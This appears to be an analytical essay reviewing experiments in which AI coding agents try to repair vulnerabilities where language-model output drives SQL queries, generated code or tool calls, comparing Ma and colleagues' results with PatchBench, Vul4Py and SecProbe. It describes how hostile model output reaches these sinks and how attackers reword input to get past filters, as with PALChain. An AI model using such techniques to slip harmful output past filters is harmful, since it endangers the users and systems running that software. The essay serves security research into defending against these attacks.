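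## What experiments with automated repair show about the boundary

Maintainers' fixes failed more often when model output controlled a tool than for other flaws, but the maintainers compared had very different amounts of time and skill. Ma and colleagues controlled for this better by giving both kinds of flaw to the same AI coding agents, programs in which a language model reads a project's files, edits the code and runs tests. On average, the agents fixed 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities on the first attempt, 10.8 percentage points less than for other vulnerabilities in LLM software. This is some evidence that the boundary between a model and the code acting on its output is unusually hard to repair, although the two groups of flaws differ in other ways and one is small.

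### How the experiment worked

The revised experiment used the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities and 75 others from LLM software where the model was not involved in the attack. Five agents, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, each ran with four models, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for a total of 20 configurations. Each agent received a problem statement compiled from CVE descriptions, advisories, issue reports and release notes, with all information about the repair removed.

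A patch had to pass security tests, which check that the attack no longer works, and functional tests, which check that the feature still works. The dataset has 429 security tests and 411 functional tests, or between three and four of each per flaw. Ma and colleagues started from a published demonstration of each attack and added variants, so that a patch could not pass just by blocking one exact input. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the maintainer's fixed version.

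That last rule makes the maintainer's patch the standard. The tests excluded any attack that also got past the maintainer's patch, so an agent's patch could pass and still leave the code vulnerable. Maintainers' patches are sometimes incomplete. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. Filters on generated code seem to do worse.

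### What the 10.8 points compare

In their introduction, Ma and colleagues describe the drop as a comparison with "conventional control vulnerabilities", but in their results table they compare the 41 flaws with the 75 others from LLM software. For conventional software they rely on other people's published scores, mostly on SWE-bench, where agents try to resolve GitHub issues, most of which are ordinary bugs. Those scores can't serve as a control group because the tasks and tests differ.

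The 75 flaws are a better comparison, but they differ from the 41 in more than whether a model is involved. They resemble conventional vulnerabilities, with many cases of path traversal and resource exhaustion, and path traversal at least has a well-known remedy. The 41 are mostly injection flaws, and some affect features designed to run generated code. An agent might do just as badly on a conventional code-injection flaw. Testing this would require comparing code-injection flaws with and without a model, preferably in the same projects.

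The software may differ too. Ma and colleagues' examples of the 75 come from Open WebUI, LiteLLM, InvokeAI and Transformers, while several of the best-known LLM-in-the-loop cases are in agent frameworks. According to *When Agents Fail* (2026), LLM agents are much less effective at fixing issues inside agent systems. Unfamiliar or fast-changing code could therefore account for some of the 10.8 points.

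The sample is also small. With 41 flaws in one group and 75 in the other, chance could shift the gap for a single configuration by about 17 points in either direction. Averaging over 20 configurations reduces this error, but not as much as 20 separate samples would, because all the configurations attempted the same flaws.

### Zero scores in small categories

In 16 of the 20 configurations, the agent fixed nothing in at least one category of LLM-in-the-loop flaw. Ma and colleagues identify database queries, tool calls and displayed output as the hardest.

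This sounds worse than it is, because these categories contain only seven, seven and four flaws. Suppose a configuration had the same 25.8% chance of fixing every flaw. It would still fail on all four display flaws about 30% of the time, and on all seven flaws in either of the other categories about 12% of the time. The chance of at least one zero among the three is

1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − 0.12)² ≈ 0.46

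so about nine of the 20 configurations would have one even if no category were harder than the rest. The actual count of 16 is well above that, which suggests that some of these flaws really are harder. But weaker models produce more zeros in any category, and a single very difficult display flaw would affect all 20 configurations at once.

The zeros for displayed output are surprising, since sanitising a chat reply is a standard fix that takes little away from users. But four cases are too few to conclude that agents can't make this fix.

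### Patches that passed only one kind of test

Ma and colleagues write that 72.3% of the generated patches passed either the security tests or the functional tests, but not both. That percentage matches 339 of 469, but the 469 includes only failed attempts that produced a patch. If every configuration attempted all 41 flaws, about 212 attempts succeeded, and the 339 would be roughly half of all patches.

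The figure also combines two different failures. Some patches pass only the security tests, so they stop the attack but break the feature, and only these show an agent sacrificing function for security. Others pass only the functional tests and may have done almost nothing, since the original code would pass those tests too.

Ma and colleagues give causes of failure only for the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, so their experiment does not show whether the difficulty of filtering model output explains this split. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much the same problem in conventional software when it tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The best agent blocked the original attack in 97.2% of tasks. It passed the full set of security tests in 81.7% and the functional tests in 70.9%, but passed both in only 59.2%, so 22.5% of its attempts passed only the security tests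 and 11.7% only the functional ones. Together these make up about 84% of its failures, compared with 72.3% in the experiment with model output.

Breaking a feature to fix a vulnerability is therefore a general weakness of these agents. In one of the conventional cases, an agent prevented a memory error by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details from encrypted connections. This stopped the attack but also disabled the extraction.

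The share of attack-blocking patches that fail functional tests depends heavily on the tests. In *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried six repair methods on 100 flaws in Python projects. Of the 119 patches that blocked an attack, 15 (12.6%) failed the project's own functional tests. For the best agent in *PatchBench*, the share is about 28%. The *PatchBench* tests also compare the program's output with that of a correctly repaired version, so they catch changes that a project's own tests may miss.

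### The patch for FinanceChatLlamaPack

The first version of the paper by Ma and colleagues describes two failed patches, one for each kind of failure. In FinanceChatLlamaPack, a model wrote SQL and the package ran it. The agent's patch wrapped the query in `text()`, a function from the Python database library SQLAlchemy, and ran it as before.

`text()` marks a string as an SQL statement and lets a developer use placeholders in it. As with GraphCypherQAChain, placeholders could not help because the model had written the entire statement. The database would still have run any query the model produced.

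Ma and colleagues say the agent failed because it did not recognise the model as part of the attack and treated the model's output as trusted. The patch certainly has the effect of trusting that output. But the public description of this flaw doesn't mention a model or a prompt, and if the agent's instructions were similar, the usual remedy for SQL injection was a reasonable choice. The failure may be partly due to how people write vulnerability records.

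A read-only database account would have limited the damage, but an agent that can only edit the package's code may not be able to set one up.

### The patch for Vanna

By contrast, the agent's repair for Vanna's charts was too restrictive. It added a function that examines the structure of the generated Python and rejects more than 20 kinds of construct, including imports and loops. It also ran the remaining code without Python's built-in functions. According to Ma and colleagues, this blocked the attack but stopped normal charts from working.

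A harmless charting program written by a model might begin by importing the charting library, or use a loop to draw one line for each region. The filter would reject both. The agent needed a list of what charting code normally does, and a flaw report is unlikely to contain one.

Ma and colleagues call a repair that breaks Vanna's core logic unacceptable. I think that is a little too strong, because Vanna can also draw charts by fixed rules. A maintainer might have accepted a strict filter if Vanna drew a plainer chart whenever the filter rejected code. The functional tests need one correct answer, but a maintainer can decide that part of the feature isn't worth the risk. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest telling agents which minor functions they may sacrifice.

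Langroid's allowlist filtered generated code and left common operations working, though it had to cover only a one-line calculation, not a whole program. The Vanna patch therefore also does not prove that such filtering is impossible.

### What the patches say about human developers

Neither patch is evidence of what the developers of LlamaIndex or Vanna believed, because the agents wrote both later, under instructions to fix a known flaw. Coding models have presumably learned from a lot of public code, so an agent that uses a filter or a standard SQL function may be copying common practice, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

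The experiment by Ma and colleagues also can't show whether people are better at these repairs. The maintainers' patches pass every security test because they were used to choose the tests. Maintainers also had options that the agents lacked. For example, LlamaIndex withdrew FinanceChatLlamaPack, which would presumably fail any test of whether the package still works.

Most of the agents' attempts at repair failed, even though the agents had a description of the flaw. A maintainer's incomplete filter is therefore weak evidence that the maintainer still trusted the model's output.

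### Replayed model output

A model can give different replies to the same prompt, so an attack might work in one test run and fail in the next. Ma and colleagues avoided this by replaying fixed examples of hostile output, so they tested every patch for a given flaw against the same attacks.

Replaying also means that a patch gets no credit for making the model less likely to write something harmful. If an agent only added a prompt instruction to refuse dangerous requests, the test would still supply the hostile output and the patch would fail. This seems right for judging the code at the sink, but it would underrate a patch that mainly reduced how often attacks succeed.

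In another way, the method is probably too lenient. A real attacker can study a filter and try new wording until something gets through, as happened with PALChain, but a replayed attack stays the same. Some of the 25.8% may therefore be filters that would fail within months of release. The functional tests are also limited, because a few fixed examples of harmless output can't represent everything a model might write for a chart.

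### Results with other models and other flaws

The first version of Ma and colleagues' paper gives an idea of how much the model matters. It used a different set of 101 flaws, chosen under the looser definition. OpenHands fixed nine of them with GPT-4o and 54 (53.5%) with GPT-5.2-Codex, the best configuration. Of the 28 prompt-related flaws, it fixed one with GPT-4o and eight (28.6%) with GPT-5.2-Codex.

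Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2-Codex. By September 2026 the best agent in *PatchBench* was running GPT-5.6 Sol, and a current model might well fix more than a quarter of the 41 flaws. No published study seems to have tested newer models on LLM-in-the-loop flaws as a separate group. The nearest results are for vulnerabilities in general and include those of *SecProbe* (2026), which gave coding agents 353 repair tasks.

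| Study | Flaws | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, revised | 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws | 25.8% on average |
| Ma and colleagues, revised | 75 other flaws in LLM software | 36.6% on average |
| Bui and colleagues | 100 flaws in Python projects | 22% to 41%, depending on the agent |
| *PatchBench* | 213 flaws in C and C++ projects | 29.6% to 59.2%, depending on the agent |
| *SecProbe* | 353 repair tasks | Under 30% for every agent |

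The differences between rows mostly reflect the tests and the models. In *SecProbe*, DeepSeek-V4 Pro passed only 24% to 25% of the tasks, so a rate of 25.8% does not by itself show that model output is a special problem. Comparing the first two rows is more informative because the same agents attempted both groups.

More computing time may not help much. When *PatchBench* raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, its best agent's success rate rose from 59.2% to 61.5%. At the lower limit, 67 of the 213 flaws were not fixed by any of the 11 agents.

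Agents do better in some real projects. Lbath and colleagues report that Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. But a low rollback rate mainly shows that the fixes didn't break anything, because an incomplete filter can stay in place for years if nobody attacks it. Lbath and colleagues consider repair the least measured part of this research and do not report results for model output separately.

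Rerunning the experiment on the same 41 flaws would also become less informative with each new model. *PatchBench* reports that about 25% of the agents' patches in an older benchmark were extremely similar to the developers' original ones, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them. The fixes for the 41 flaws date from 2023 to 2025, and many are public. A model trained later could score well by reproducing LangChain's fixes from its training data.

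Because code patches for MCP tool servers tend to be incomplete and need expertise, Shi and colleagues instead propose adding security guidance to the tool descriptions that the model reads, so that the model avoids dangerous calls. This takes less work than rewriting each server and could reduce the number of successful attacks. But it would fail a replay test completely, because the server code would still accept every call it accepted before.
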